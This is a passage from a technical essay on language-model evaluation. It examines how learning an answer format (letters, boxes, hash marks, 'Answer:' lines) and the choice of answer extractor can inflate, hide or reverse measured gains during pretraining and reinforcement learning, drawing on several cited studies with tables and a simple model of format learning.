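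The training loss is evidence that the low-scoring runs recovered from losing their output head and could still produce text normally. Across the 80 seeds, its distribution had a single smooth hump, with no separate group of broken models. The loss on MMLU answers, however, fell into clusters, and for the 10% mixture a statistical test rejected a single hump (p < 0.001). Because this loss is continuous, the split between the runs doesn't come from marking answers simply right or wrong.

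Averaging over seeds would have hidden the split between runs. If 40 of the 80 runs score 0% and the other 40 score 30%, the average is 15%, which none of the runs scored. As the share of MMLU questions grows, more runs fall in the higher-scoring group, so the average climbs gradually even though each run has either learned the format or not.

The same study has a second example, from grammar. Small models learned to turn statements into questions, either by the correct English rule or by a shortcut that moves the first auxiliary verb to the front. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the shortcut gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Nearly all three-layer models scored around 70% on sentences where the two rules give different results. Most six-layer models scored 100%, while some scored 0%. If seven out of ten six-layer models had learned the rule, their average would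 also be 70%, so the average doesn't show whether every model partly learned the rule or most models learned it fully.

A plot of a single run, by contrast, may show a dramatic jump where another seed would have jumped earlier, later or not at all. Developers usually pretrain a large model only once, so nobody has measured how much the timing of its jumps would vary between seeds. Zhao and colleagues' experiment is only indirect evidence about timing, though, because they varied the data and the model size and compared the runs at the end of training.

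### One fact in six formats

Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, tracked 230 facts through the training of one model, OLMo-3-7B. They used 105 checkpoints, 100 of them from the main stage of pretraining and spaced about 14,000 steps apart. The facts were simple, such as a country's capital, a company's home city or the instrument a musician plays. They asked for each fact in six formats, with ten wordings per format, and put the correct option in every position in the multiple-choice versions.

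Their criterion used probabilities, so it didn't need an extractor. They rescaled the probability the model gave to the first token of the correct answer so that 0 meant chance and 1 meant certainty. A fact counted as retrievable in a format when its rescaled average over the wordings exceeded 0.6. This corresponds to an average probability above 60% when the model must produce the answer itself, 70% with four options and 80% with two. A format counted as learned at the first checkpoint where at least a quarter of the facts were retrievable in it.

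| Format | Example or task | Learned at |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | "The capital city of France is" | 70,000 steps |
| Fill in the blank | "The capital city of France is ___." | 70,000 steps |
| Open question | "What is the capital city of France?" | 85,000 steps |
| Multiple choice | The same question with four numbered options | 99,000 steps |
| Negated multiple choice | "What is NOT the capital city of France?", two options | 868,000 steps |
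| Verification | Judge "The capital city of France is Paris" true or false | End of the later long-context stage |

The first three dates in the table, 70,000, 85,000 and 99,000 steps, are from neighbouring checkpoints. Their order is plausible, but another seed might well have changed the gaps between them. The delay for negated questions is much harder to explain this way. A researcher who tested only negated questions would have dated this knowledge about twelve times too late, even though the questions concern the same capitals and companies.

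Elhelo and colleagues tested and rejected the idea, suggested by the results so far, that a model has a single store of facts and gains access to it one format at a time. If that were so, a model that could retrieve a fact in one format should also retrieve it in any other format it had learned. In 47.9% of the 1,031 fact-format combinations they could test, the model failed to do so by the expected checkpoint. For a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, the figure was 50.3%.

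Facts that the 7B model could complete in a sentence usually carried over to the other formats, at rates between 62% and 94%, but facts it could retrieve in one of the two multiple-choice formats carried over to formats other than verification only 3% to 42% of the time. This makes sense because a model needs less knowledge to pick Paris from a list of four cities than to come up with it unaided. Multiple choice can therefore be the more sensitive test for some facts, even though the model learned that format later.

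The paper's threshold for counting a format as learned is rather low. When multiple choice first met it, as many as three quarters of the facts still couldn't be retrieved in that format. A model with one store of facts shared across formats, and a half-learned format, would produce many of the same failures.

A second analysis addresses part of this objection. Elhelo and colleagues split the variation in the model's answer probabilities into parts due to the fact, the format, and particular pairings of the two, with the remainder due to wording. A general weakness in one format would lower the probabilities for all facts about equally and show up in the format part. At the earliest checkpoint, that part accounted for 84% of the variation and the fact for only 3%. In the finished model, the format part had shrunk to 3%, but the pairings accounted for 23%. So even after the model had mastered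 the formats in general, it could still retrieve some facts in one format but not another.

They also searched finished OLMo-2 and Gemma-2 models for the components behind this. For facts about official languages in OLMo-2-7B, switching off a small set of neurons and attention heads lowered accuracy on one fact in one format by 29% to 89%, while accuracy on the same fact in other formats fell by at most 8%. Because the search favoured sets with this selectivity, the result shows that such sets exist, but not how much of the model's knowledge is organised this way.

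A Gemma-2 model made up for much of the damage when it could write out its reasoning before answering. Its accuracy on facts about landmarks fell by 12% to 30%, compared with 20% to 72% when it had to answer immediately. A model that fails a direct question may therefore still get the fact right if it can reason first.

### Questions with the answer in the prompt

To find out when a model learns to use answer letters, an evaluator needs questions that require no knowledge. Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) made such a test, called Colors, in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*. A typical prompt is "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?", followed by four colours labelled A to D. The answer is already in the prompt, so the model only has to give the matching letter, a skill known as symbol binding. The test has 105 questions, each asked four times, with the right answer in a different position each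 time. Three solved examples come before each question.

They ran the test on checkpoints of OLMo 0724 7B, an earlier model than the one Elhelo and colleagues studied. Accuracy was close to chance at 80,000 steps and close to 100% at 100,000. Some checkpoints that did almost perfectly on Colors still did poorly on harder multiple-choice benchmarks. A general inability to use answer letters can't explain those low scores.

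Du and colleagues' models, by contrast, improved from the beginning of training on RACE, a reading test with lettered questions about a passage. Colors should be easier than RACE because the prompt contains the answer word for word, yet OLMo failed at it for the first 80,000 steps. The models and their training data differ, and Du and colleagues' models may have seen more lettered questions. Running Colors on their checkpoints would test this with little compute.

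Wiegreffe and colleagues also studied where a finished model, OLMo 0724 7B Instruct, binds answers to letters. They ran the same question twice with the right answer under different letters, then copied the internal state at one layer from one run into the other. Copying the state at layer 24 of 32 was enough to change the model's answer, and a single attention head was responsible for most of the effect. The same layer mattered on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. This is good evidence that the model uses one mechanism for letters across different kinds of questions, separate from its knowledge of the subject matter.

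The mechanism has limits. When Wiegreffe and colleagues labelled the options Q, Z, R and X, the model favoured A, B, C and D in its middle layers, though those labels weren't in the prompt, and switched to the right ones only at layer 29.

When this skill appears also depends on the measure. At 100,000 and 200,000 steps, the right letter already scored highest of the four, but only by a small margin, which grew with further training until the model gave that letter nearly all its probability. A test that picks the highest-scoring of the four letters would therefore detect the skill earlier than one that requires a probability of 70%, as Elhelo and colleagues did, and a test that requires the model to write the letter in free text might detect it later still. Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, found a similar lag in OLMo-2-7B. By 42 billion tokens, its internal states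 already reflected which of several facts in the prompt a question was about, but the model couldn't yet answer such questions reliably.

### The same benchmark with and without letters

Colors shows when a model starts using answer letters, but not whether it already had relevant knowledge. To check that, an evaluator can test the same checkpoints on the same benchmark questions in both cloze and multiple-choice form. Gu and colleagues did this with MMLU during the training of OLMo-7B-0424. Early in training, the cloze score already gave a useful signal while the multiple-choice score was still random. The multiple-choice score began to rise at around 400 billion tokens and later overtook the cloze score, which levelled off.

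The cloze curve shows that the model knew something about MMLU's subjects before 400 billion tokens, which the multiple-choice curve alone would not have revealed. It also casts doubt on the idea in the 2022 report that such questions need a very large model. In Gu and colleagues' results, Pythia-1B scored 31.1% on MMLU with cloze scoring, and Pythia-6.7B scored 37.7%. Pythia-1B's score is only six points above chance, but luck is not a plausible explanation on some 14,000 questions, and the model is a tenth of the size at which the models in the 2022 report still scored no better than chance.

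Gu and colleagues recommend running both formulations on every model and keeping the better score. This is sensible for ranking finished models, since weak models aren't marked down for a format they can't use. But a training curve plotted this way follows the cloze score until the two scores cross and the multiple-choice score afterwards, so it can bend upwards at the crossing because the measurement has changed. Plotting both scores avoids this.

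Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a guide based on the training of the 3-billion-parameter model SmolLM3, recommends cloze scoring for ablations, the short training runs developers use to compare designs before committing to a large one. In the main run, Hugging Face adds the multiple-choice formulation because it gives a better signal later in training. Free text becomes the main format only after pretraining, when developers want to know whether the model can write useful responses.

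The advice matters because these runs are small. Hugging Face's standard ablation trains a 1-billion-parameter model on 45 billion tokens, and its larger ones train the 3B model on 100 billion. If these models learn to answer with letters about as slowly as OLMo-7B-0424, every design would score about 25% on multiple-choice MMLU, and the differences between them would be noise.

Any difference that did appear could also mislead. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, the share of multiple-choice questions in the training data determined whether a model stayed in the group scoring near 0%. A developer who compared two pretraining datasets by their early multiple-choice scores might therefore choose the one with more quizzes, believing it contained more knowledge. Fine-tuning every model on the task before the comparison is another way to even out differences in practice with the format, though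 it changes the models.

For benchmarks with free-text answers, Hugging Face also advises developers to reproduce published scores before they train anything, and to read some outputs by hand to check that the code extracts the answers correctly.

### What a late multiple-choice onset dates

Binding an answer to a letter is a real skill that a model has to learn. OLMo's rise on Colors can't come from a constant preference for one letter, because the right answer appeared equally often in every position. A model with this skill can choose from a list it has never seen, which is useful outside benchmarks too. A researcher who reports that a model learned to answer multiple-choice questions at 400 billion tokens may be right, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the model also learned the chemistry and law in those questions at that point.

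If a checkpoint gives the right answer in any fair format, the model had learned it by then, even if it does badly in other formats. If it fails in one format, it may lack the knowledge or be unable to use it in that format. The model therefore acquired the knowledge no later than its earliest success in any fair format. Testing an easier format can reveal an earlier success and so make that date earlier, but further failures can't make it later.

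It is unclear how much knowledge an early cloze score represents. A model gets the question about the Earth's core right if it gives "iron" a higher probability than each of the three wrong options. A loose association between the words might be enough for that, and the model might never produce "iron" by itself. Elhelo and colleagues' completion test is stricter, because the model has to give the right word a probability of about 60% without seeing any options. OLMo-3-7B passed it for a quarter of the facts by 70,000 steps, but those were simple facts about countries and companies, far easier than most of MMLU.

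Learning to answer with letters explains only part of the rise in a multiple-choice score. A model that sees the options can also compare them and rule some out, which cloze scoring doesn't allow, and it keeps learning facts while it learns the format. The cloze curve helps separate these effects. If it keeps its earlier slope while the multiple-choice score rises above 25%, most of the sudden rise probably comes from the model learning to use the options. If both curves turn upwards at the same checkpoint, the model has probably learned something about the subjects as well.

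Wiegreffe and colleagues report that all their models scored 100% on Colors when they could answer with the colour itself, but they don't say whether this includes the checkpoint at 80,000 steps. Testing that checkpoint would strengthen the evidence from Colors. If it could already write "yellow" but still chose letters at random, the letters were the only obstacle. Otherwise, it was still learning to copy a word from the prompt, and the jump to nearly 100% reflects more than symbol binding.

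## Evidence from fine-tuning and reinforcement learning: the same outputs read by two extractors

When a score rises during fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, the evaluator has usually stored the model's outputs. The evaluator can then run a second extractor over the outputs from before and after training and see how much of the rise remains. Both extractors read the same outputs, so any difference between their results comes from the extractors. This is a more direct test than comparing cloze and multiple-choice scores, because changing the format there also changes the question, which the model may find easier or harder.

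### How to split a gain

Lyu uses this design to divide a gain into two parts. Suppose that h is the extractor behind the reported score, and that f is a fixed extractor, which accepts an answer either in a box or in ordinary text. Each extractor reads both models' outputs and gives its own gain:

reported gain = accuracy(trained model, h) − accuracy(base model, h)

fixed gain = accuracy(trained model, f) − accuracy(base model, f)

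The format gain is what the first has beyond the second, and the format share expresses it as a fraction:

format gain = reported gain − fixed gain

format share = format gain / reported gain

The two models that answered the question about Anna's running speed were compared on 500 ARC-Challenge questions. The measured accuracy gain from RLVR is 30.6 points with an extractor that reads only boxed answers, but 9.8 points with Lyu's fixed extractor on the same outputs. The format gain is therefore 20.8 points, and the format share is 68%.

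The format share is unstable when the reported gain is small. If the score rises 1 point under the reported extractor but falls 2 points under the fixed one, the format share is 300%. To keep such cases from dominating, Lyu sums the gains over many comparisons before dividing. Each comparison is one pair of models on one benchmark, with one prompt and one reported extractor.

The fixed extractor also has to read both models about equally well. Lyu's looks for an option letter in a box, after "the answer is", after "Answer:", alone on a line, or after "option" or "choice", and marks the question wrong if it finds none. Looser patterns can leave fewer answers unread, but they may also read one model better than the other. A looser extractor from one of Lyu's pilots read 80.4% of a base model's outputs and 99.8% of its trained successor's. On those outputs it gave a format share of 55%, versus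 88% under the stricter rules, because it credited the trained model with answers it would have missed in the base model.

### Four pairs of 7B models

Lyu tested seven pairs of models, each made up of a public base model and a version of it that other researchers had trained with RLVR alone. Every model answered up to 500 questions from each of eight benchmarks, once with a prompt that asked for a boxed answer and once with a plain prompt. The main result concerns three multiple-choice benchmarks outside the mathematics rewarded in training: MMLU, its harder successor MMLU-Pro, and ARC-Challenge.

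Only four pairs contribute to that result. Two are built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one on Qwen2.5-7B and one on Mistral-7B. A pair built on DeepSeek-Math-7B is excluded because it showed no clear gain to divide. Two pairs built on Qwen2.5-1.5B are excluded because that base model hit the token limit on almost every question, which left the fixed extractor with hardly any answers to read.

Over 46 comparisons from these four pairs, the average gain was 22.5 points with extractors copied from public code and 4.0 points with the fixed extractor. The pooled format share is 82%, with a 95% interval from 77% to 87%.

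That interval accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of questions. Leaving out any one pair changes the share by at most about three points, but this is limited reassurance because the three Qwen pairs supply 98.5% of the reported gain and one research group released all four trained models.

The share is large because the trained models boxed their answers more often than the base models did. Across six pairs, among outputs where the fixed extractor found an answer, 26.6% from the base models contained a box, compared with 58.3% from the trained models. In the four pooled pairs, the figure rose from 29.5% to 66.9%. Most of the base models' other answers came after "the answer is" or "Answer:". The token limit can't explain the difference, because the gap was wider on questions where neither model reached the limit (34.7% compared with 81.9%).

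The results were very different on MATH-500 and GSM8K, whose mathematics problems don't list answer options. Both the base models and the trained models boxed 96% to 97% of the answers that the fixed extractor could read. The average gain was 9.7 points with the box-only extractors and 9.6 with the fixed extractor. So the method doesn't classify every gain as a format gain, and RLVR does seem to have improved answers to the kind of problem it rewarded.

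The main benchmarks cover different subjects from MATH-500 and GSM8K, and they also have lettered options. Lyu also tried multiple-choice mathematics, but the share moved by more than 50 points depending on which comparisons were counted. The results therefore don't show whether the format gain comes from the unfamiliar subjects or the lettered options, and we can't conclude that the training taught mathematics but only formatting elsewhere.

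### How much depends on the extractor

The reported gain varies greatly with the extractor. Lyu applied four public extractors and the fixed one to the ARC-Challenge outputs from the first example.

| Extractor | Where it looks | Gain from RLVR, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation code for the MATH dataset | Last box | +30.6 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Last box | +30.6 |
| Lyu's fixed extractor | Box or stated answer | +9.8 |
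| Qwen2.5-Math | Box, then letters in the text | +1.0 |
| OpenAI's simple-evals | A line with "Answer:" | −1.8 |

The fixed extractor probably overstates the real gain here. It found no answer in 56 of the base model's outputs, compared with 7 of the trained model's. In 43 of those 56, the Qwen2.5-Math extractor found the correct option, which the base model had usually written out in full on its own line. The true gain may be close to zero, and formatting may account for well over 68% of the measured gain.

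Across all 112 combinations of model pair, benchmark and prompt, the largest and smallest reported gains differ by a median of 15 points. The headline figure of 82% also depends on which extractors are used to measure the reported gains. The two box-only extractors give shares of 85% and 83%, while the Qwen2.5-Math extractor, which also reads letters in the text, gives 56%.

Lyu wrote the fixed extractor, so an independent check was important. The language-model readers read 2,720 responses from base and trained models. Where the extractor had found a letter, the readers chose the same one in 98.6% of cases. Using the readers' answers instead of the extractor's gives a format share of 77%.

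The difference comes from responses that the fixed extractor couldn't read. The option the readers found in those responses was correct 52.2% of the time for the trained models and 39.1% for the base models, so the extractor had lowered the trained models' scores slightly more. The sample is too small to show whether 77% and 82% really differ. Either way, most of the gain measured with these extractors for the 7B pairs came from where the models wrote their answers.

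### Where the result breaks down

The figure does not hold for the one larger pair with enough gains to analyse, Qwen2.5-32B and its successor DAPO-Qwen-32B, which Wen and colleagues also studied. The format share for this pair is 2.1%, with an interval from about −19% to 20%. Before generating the outputs, Lyu said that a share below 40% on this pair would limit the main result to models of 7B or smaller.

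When the prompt asked for a box, the 32B base model used one in 99.2% of its outputs, so training could barely raise that rate. The base models in the four smaller pairs averaged 42.2%. Model size could explain the difference, but the 32B pair also came from a different laboratory and used a different training recipe, DAPO, and one pair isn't enough to separate these causes.

The 2.1% also reflects a coincidence. Seven of the nine comparisons used the plain prompt. With that prompt, the base model almost never boxed its answers, and the trained model did so in only 14.8% of its outputs. In these comparisons, the MATH extractor measured gains of 9.8 to 12.2 points, all from those few boxed answers. The fixed extractor, which could read most of the outputs, measured gains of 10.4 to 12.8 points. The two sets of gains are similar in size but come from largely different answers. Subtracting one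 from the other therefore gives a format gain near zero, even though the MATH extractor's score rose because the trained model had started to use boxes. A format share is easier to trust when it is reported with both models' extraction rates.

Prompts can change the format share just as much. In the MMLU pilot with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Lyu replaced the default system message with a different request for a boxed letter, and the format share was 31%. It was 88% and 86% for the same pair and benchmark with the two main prompts. Much of the pilot's gain came from stating an answer at all. Under the definition, only a change in the place or form of an answer counts as format, so that part stays in the fixed gain.

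The 19-point loss for Llama-3.1-8B came from outputs that the fixed extractor could no longer parse. After RLVR, the extraction rate fell from 90% to 68% on ARC-Challenge and from 70% to 38% on MMLU. Accuracy on the extracted answers was 73.8% before training and 75.5% after. The score did not change under the MATH extractor, which could not parse either model's outputs, and rose 5 points under the Open-Reasoner-Zero extractor. Lyu's rule about similar extraction rates correctly excludes this pair from the pooled result.

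Lyu has not measured how much of any developer's published gain came from format. The SimpleRL-Zoo paper reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 38.0% to 56.6% on MMLU, using a script based on the Qwen2.5-Math evaluation code. On Lyu's own outputs for the same two models, that code's extractor gives a loss of 12 points, the fixed extractor a gain of 3 to 4, and the box-only extractor a gain of 22 to 32. The two evaluations used different prompts, sampling and questions, so nobody can work out from these numbers how much of the published 18.6-point gain came from format.

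Published results could easily include gains from learning the answer format, though. Lyu surveyed 18 recent releases and found 17 sets of results on multiple-choice benchmarks outside mathematics and code. For at least 13 of those sets, developers had extracted the answers from generated text.

### From 11% to 75% on GSM8K

Chang and colleagues ran the training themselves, so they could change the answer format while holding the rest fixed. They trained instruction-tuned models on GSM8K for 100 steps with the GRPO algorithm and asked the models to put the final answer after four hash marks. Their strict extractor takes the first number after the hash marks. The lenient one does the same when it can, and otherwise takes the last number in the response.

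With the lenient extractor as the fixed one, Lyu's definition gives these format shares for their runs:

| Model | Strict score before | Strict score after | Strict gain, in points | Lenient gain, in points | Format share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 11.1% | 75.4% | 64.3 | 4.6 | 93% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 10.2% | 41.5% | 31.3 | 5.2 | 84% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 65.6% | 85.4% | 19.9 | 4.1 | 79% |
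| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.7% | 91.6% | 13.9 | −0.2 | 101% |

Measured with the lenient extractor, Qwen2.5-1.5B has an accuracy of 70.7% before these 100 steps, though a chart of strict scores would make it seem to learn grade-school arithmetic during them. Its lenient score rises by 4.6 points, a small gain but too large to be explained by the particular questions in the test. The gain is similar, at 3.9 points, when measured with Math-Verify, a public tool that parses mathematical answers in many notations.

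Changing the prompt produces much of the jump without any training. When Chang and colleagues rephrased the request, the untrained Qwen model's strict score rose from 11.1% to 54.4%, while its lenient score stayed at 70.7%. Including one solved example in the prompt had a similar effect, giving a strict score of 55.5%. A researcher using the rephrased request would have measured a strict gain of 20 points from the same training, less than a third of the original gain.

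The choice of format matters as much as the wording. In another pair of runs, Qwen2.5-1.5B gained 69.1 points when the prompt and reward specified hash marks, but only 6.9 with boxes, which it already used. SmolLM2 gained about 30 points with either format because it had mastered neither at the start. In another control, the reward required a correct answer but did not require hash marks. Qwen's average strict gain then fell from 62.7 points to 7.3, although individual runs ranged from a loss of 10 to a gain of 22.

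In an extreme case, Qwen2.5-1.5B's score on 500 newly written arithmetic problems rose after training from 1.0% to 98.8% under strict scoring, but only from 98.4% to 98.8% under lenient scoring. The model always chose its most probable next token in these tests. Before training, it could already solve nearly all the problems but almost never wrote its answers after hash marks.

SmolLM2's results on the same problems show that even a lenient extractor may miss some of the untrained model's correct answers, which makes the real improvement look larger than it was. The model's strict score rose from 18.4% to 87.8% with training. Its accuracy before training was 62.2% with the lenient extractor and 77.8% with Math-Verify, and its accuracy after training was 87.8% with both. Format therefore accounts for 63% of the strict gain if measured with the lenient extractor, and 86% if measured with Math-Verify.

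Taking many attempts per question doesn't avoid the problem, so it also affects arguments based on Pass@K. With 256 attempts at each GSM8K question, only the trained Qwen model solved 49 of the questions under strict extraction, and only the untrained one solved 5. Under Math-Verify, the counts were 3 and 10. The strict scores would support the claim that training had extended what the model could solve, but scoring the same responses with Math-Verify doesn't support it.

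#### What human readers found

These extractors are all programs and can make the same mistakes, so Chang and colleagues had two annotators from outside the project read 625 responses. The annotators recorded each response's final answer without seeing the correct one, then judged whether that answer was right. A third person settled disagreements but left some cases unresolved.

For Qwen2.5-1.5B on GSM8K, the annotators' judgments imply a gain of 2.1 to 4.8 points in correct committed answers, depending on how unresolved responses are counted. The gain measured by the lenient extractor, 4.6 points, falls within this range. But the estimate comes from a sample of only 166 of the 2,638 responses, and the full confidence interval runs from a loss of 27 points to a gain of 30, so the labels can't show whether the model improved.

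They provide much better evidence that the strict score exaggerated the improvement. Even at the lower end of the interval, the strict score rose 34 points more than the human score, so more than half of its 64-point rise did not come from better answers. For SmolLM2, the excess was at least 7 of 31 points.

### When the learned format gets in the way

If training has merely taught a model one answer format, it might use that format even when the prompt asks for another. Chang and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B. They trained one copy to put its answers in boxes and another to put them after hash marks, then asked each copy for both formats. They repeated the experiment with five random seeds.

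Before training, when asked to put its answer after hash marks, the model did so in 95% of responses. After training on boxed answers, it did so in 60%, 26%, 98%, 60% and 21% of responses across the five seeds. In the four runs that got worse, nearly every response without an answer after hash marks had a box instead. The same four runs also got worse with two other wordings of the request, while the other run improved again.

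The strict extractor's scores could easily make this look like a loss of mathematical ability. In the first run, the model trained to box its answers scored 56% under strict extraction when asked for the hash-mark format, down from 78% before training. Under Math-Verify, however, a mismatch between the trained and requested formats lowered the score by about one point at most in any of the five runs.

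The effect doesn't always occur. Chang and colleagues repeated the experiment with OLMo-2-7B and two data formats, JSON and XML. Before training, the model produced these formats on request more than 97% of the time. Training on one hardly affected its use of the other. High initial compliance can't fully explain this, because Qwen showed the effect despite starting at 95%.

Ordinary fine-tuning on worked solutions can create the same preference. Chang and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B on the same 7,377 GSM8K solutions, except that the final answer was marked with hash marks for one copy and a box for the other. The training prompts didn't mention a format. The copy trained on hash marks scored about 54% when asked for hash marks and 0% when asked for a box, because it kept using hash marks. The copy trained on boxes showed the reverse pattern.

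This fine-tuning also made both versions worse at solving the problems, with lenient accuracy falling from 70% to about 55%. The original model had scored only 11% on the full GSM8K test when the strict extractor looked for hash marks, so under strict scoring the copy trained on hash marks would seem to have improved greatly. A format gain can therefore hide a real loss as well as inflate a real improvement.

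The learned format can even turn a correct answer into a wrong one. GSM8K answers are nearly all whole numbers. When Chang and colleagues gave MATH-500 problems to a 7B model trained on GSM8K with hash marks, it often put a bare whole number after the marks, regardless of what it had worked out. In one response it calculated −50 and boxed it, but then reported "#### 50". In another, it reported the complex number 6 + 9i as 69.

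After training, 67 of the 500 responses had a correct answer in a box and a wrong one after the hash marks, up from 3 before training. Math-Verify may give credit for the boxed answer, but a user who follows the instructions will read the wrong one. On the 180 problems whose answer is not a non-negative whole number, the number of correct answers after the hash marks fell from 87 to 13. On the other 320, it rose from 178 to 246, so the overall total fell only slightly, from 265 to 259.

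### Rewarding the format alone

Another way to estimate the effect of format is to reward only format. *Spurious Rewards* does this by rewarding a model for putting its answer in a box, but the reported gain depends on the version of the paper. Chandak and colleagues quote 16.4 points, from an earlier version. The version of 12 June 2025 reports 13.8 points, compared with 29.1 for rewarding correct answers. The gain may have changed because the later figures come from 300 training steps, while the chart in Graphcore Research's review shows scores after 150.

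In the June figures, rewarding any boxed answer, correct or not, produced 47% of the gain from rewarding correct answers. The equivalent figure for the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was 77% in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*.

The format share is how much of a gain disappears when a fixed extractor reads both sets of outputs. Neither percentage measures this, because these experiments show what a model learned from a certain reward. A model rewarded for boxing its answers may have to finish its solutions to get the reward, and then more of them will be correct, as the QwQ-32B readings suggest for the 1.5B model.

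Rewarding format alone can also reduce accuracy. In a small test from 2026, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct was trained on 100 GSM8K problems and rewarded for enclosing an answer in the requested tags, whether or not the answer was right. Compliance rose from 43.8% to 100%, but accuracy fell from 22.8% to 2.5%, as measured by an extractor that takes the last number and ignores the tags. The reward did not penalize the model for skipping the working and putting an arbitrary number between the tags.

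A second run rewarded correct answers found by a lenient extractor, whether or not they were tagged. Accuracy rose from 0.258 to 0.335, but the share of responses with the tags fell from 39.0% to 6.2%. An evaluator who counted only tagged answers would have seen the score fall sharply even though the model had improved. When a third run rewarded both correct answers and tags, 83.8% of responses had the tags and accuracy was 0.325. Each run used only one seed and the test sets were small, so the exact figures could easily change, but a fall from 23% to 2.5% is hard to attribute to chance.

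These outcomes probably differ because of what the model can already do and how it can earn the reward. Qwen2.5-Math strongly tended to solve problems step by step before boxing a result, so a reward for boxes could reinforce both the reasoning and the box. According to Graphcore Research, the spurious rewards that helped the Qwen models did not help Llama 3 or OLMo 2. A higher score after format-only training is therefore weak evidence about what RLVR does in general.

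### Qwen3 and the "Answer:" line

A format learned in training can also lower a model's starting score when someone trains it further. In *Answer Format Sensitivity in Qwen3 Math Reasoning Evaluation*, Sang, Xu and colleagues describe this happening while they built a reinforcement learning pipeline. Their training data included an instruction to write the result on a last line beginning with "Answer:", and their extractor looked for that line. Four Qwen3 models scored 20 to 40 points or more below the developer's figures on MATH-500.

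The models tended strongly to box their answers. On MATH-500, their scores without any format instruction were within 2.1 points of their scores with a request for a box. With the "Answer:" instruction, they sometimes boxed the correct result, and the extractor could not match it.

Sang and colleagues counted these cases over 560 problems from MATH-500 and two AIME exams, with 16 attempts at each problem. The last column of the table shows the average over the same problems when the prompt asked for a boxed answer and the extractor read boxed answers.

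| Model | Score with the "Answer:" rule | Score after adding missed boxed answers | Score with a boxed prompt and rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 35.6% | 53.7% | 74.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 55.2% | 64.8% | 74.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 48.5% | 52.4% | 77.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 48.4% | 51.1% | 76.1% |

Training the 4B model from this starting point could have raised its score by 18 points just by moving correct answers from the box to the last line. The 32B model would have gained less than 3 points from the same change. The larger models were better at using the requested line, which fits Lyu's finding that the 32B base model boxed nearly all its answers when asked.

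Missed boxes explain about half of the shortfall for the two smaller models, but only 14% for the 14B model and 10% for the 32B one. Sang and colleagues suggest that the instruction itself made the models reason less well. That may be right, but they also changed how the program compared answers. The boxed rule accepted equivalent expressions, whereas the "Answer:" rule required an exact string match, so a correct fraction in different notation would count as wrong even on the right line. Applying the boxed rule's comparison to the stored "Answer:" lines would show how much of the remaining gap is a loss of ability.

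## Whether the format or the answers change first

Applying two answer extractors to outputs from before and after training shows how much of a gain came from format, but not when the format changed or whether the answers had already begun to improve by then. In the run that trained a model on a single problem, boxed responses and correct answers rose together for 60 steps, so that run doesn't show which changed first. There is a theoretical reason to expect the format to change first, and quickly.

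### Why a format can switch abruptly

When a model learns to box its last number, it can do so on almost any question, because the choice of marker hardly depends on the subject. A parser can therefore start reading its answers across subjects at about the same time. Learning to add fractions, by contrast, improves the model's answers to questions that involve fractions.

A small calculation shows how sharp the switch can be. Suppose that an output earns a reward of 1 if the extractor finds an answer and the answer is right, and 0 otherwise. The expected reward J is then the same as accuracy, the extraction rate q times the correctness u of the extracted answers:

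J = q × u.

Suppose also that a single number z inside the model sets its preference for the requested format, through the logistic function:

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here z is the log-odds of a readable output, log(q / (1 − q)). At z = 0, half the outputs are readable. The slope of the logistic function is q(1 − q), so the effect on the reward of a small change in each quantity is

dJ/dz = u × q × (1 − q) and dJ/du = q.

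The table gives the values for a model that is right on 60% of questions throughout.

| Extraction rate q | Log-odds z | Expected reward J | Push towards the format, dJ/dz | Push towards correct answers, dJ/du |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −2.94 | 0.03 | 0.029 | 0.05 |
| 25% | −1.10 | 0.15 | 0.113 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.30 | 0.150 | 0.50 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.45 | 0.113 | 0.75 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 0.57 | 0.029 | 0.95 |

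The push towards the format is about five times as strong in the middle of the switch as at 5% or 95%, which are about 5.9 units of log-odds apart. If training moves z in proportion to the push, q grows in proportion to u × [q(1 − q)]². Integrating this shows that a model starting at 1% takes about 1.7 times as long to reach 5% as it then takes to go from 5% to 95%. Going from 25% to 75% takes only a fifth of the time from 5% to 95%. On a chart, the score therefore looks flat for a long time and then rises sharply, even though u stays constant.

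The last column shows why the answers might improve later than the format. When the parser can extract 5% of answers, a one-point gain in accuracy adds only 0.05 points to the expected reward. At 95%, the same gain adds 0.95 points. The model therefore gets little training signal for correctness until the parser can extract most of its answers.

In this calculation, the speed of the switch is proportional to u, so a model that is right 60% of the time learns the format twice as fast as one that is right 30% of the time. Even a score jump that comes entirely from learning the format therefore carries some information about ability, because a more capable model tends to make it sooner.

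This model is much simplified. Real networks have no single parameter for the format, correctness may depend on the format, and u may improve for reasons outside the formula. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is small when successes are rare. With large groups and u at 60%, this moves the strongest push to an extraction rate of about 40%, and at a rate of 5% the push is half its maximum instead of a fifth. The early flat stretch gets shorter, but the switch is still fastest near the middle. Pretraining has no such reward, so the argument about lagging correctness doesn't apply there, but the argument about a shared choice does.

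*MiMo* (2025), Xiaomi's report on a family of 7-billion-parameter models, describes a mathematics reward that depends only on whether the Math-Verify library judges the response correct, with no separate reward for format. After training with this reward, the base model's score rose from 37.4% to 93.6% on MATH-500 and from 32.9% to 56.4% on the AIME 2024 exam.

The starting score on MATH-500 looks too low. In Xiaomi's comparison, GPT-4o solves 9.3% of the AIME problems and 74.6% of MATH-500, so a base model that solves a third of AIME should score far above 37.4% on the easier set. The report also lists 37.4% as the base model's four-shot, exact-match score on the MATH benchmark. The MATH-500 scores before and after training therefore probably come from different evaluations, and the 23-point rise on AIME is a better measure of the training's effect than the 56-point rise on MATH-500.

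### Thirteen checkpoints of one run

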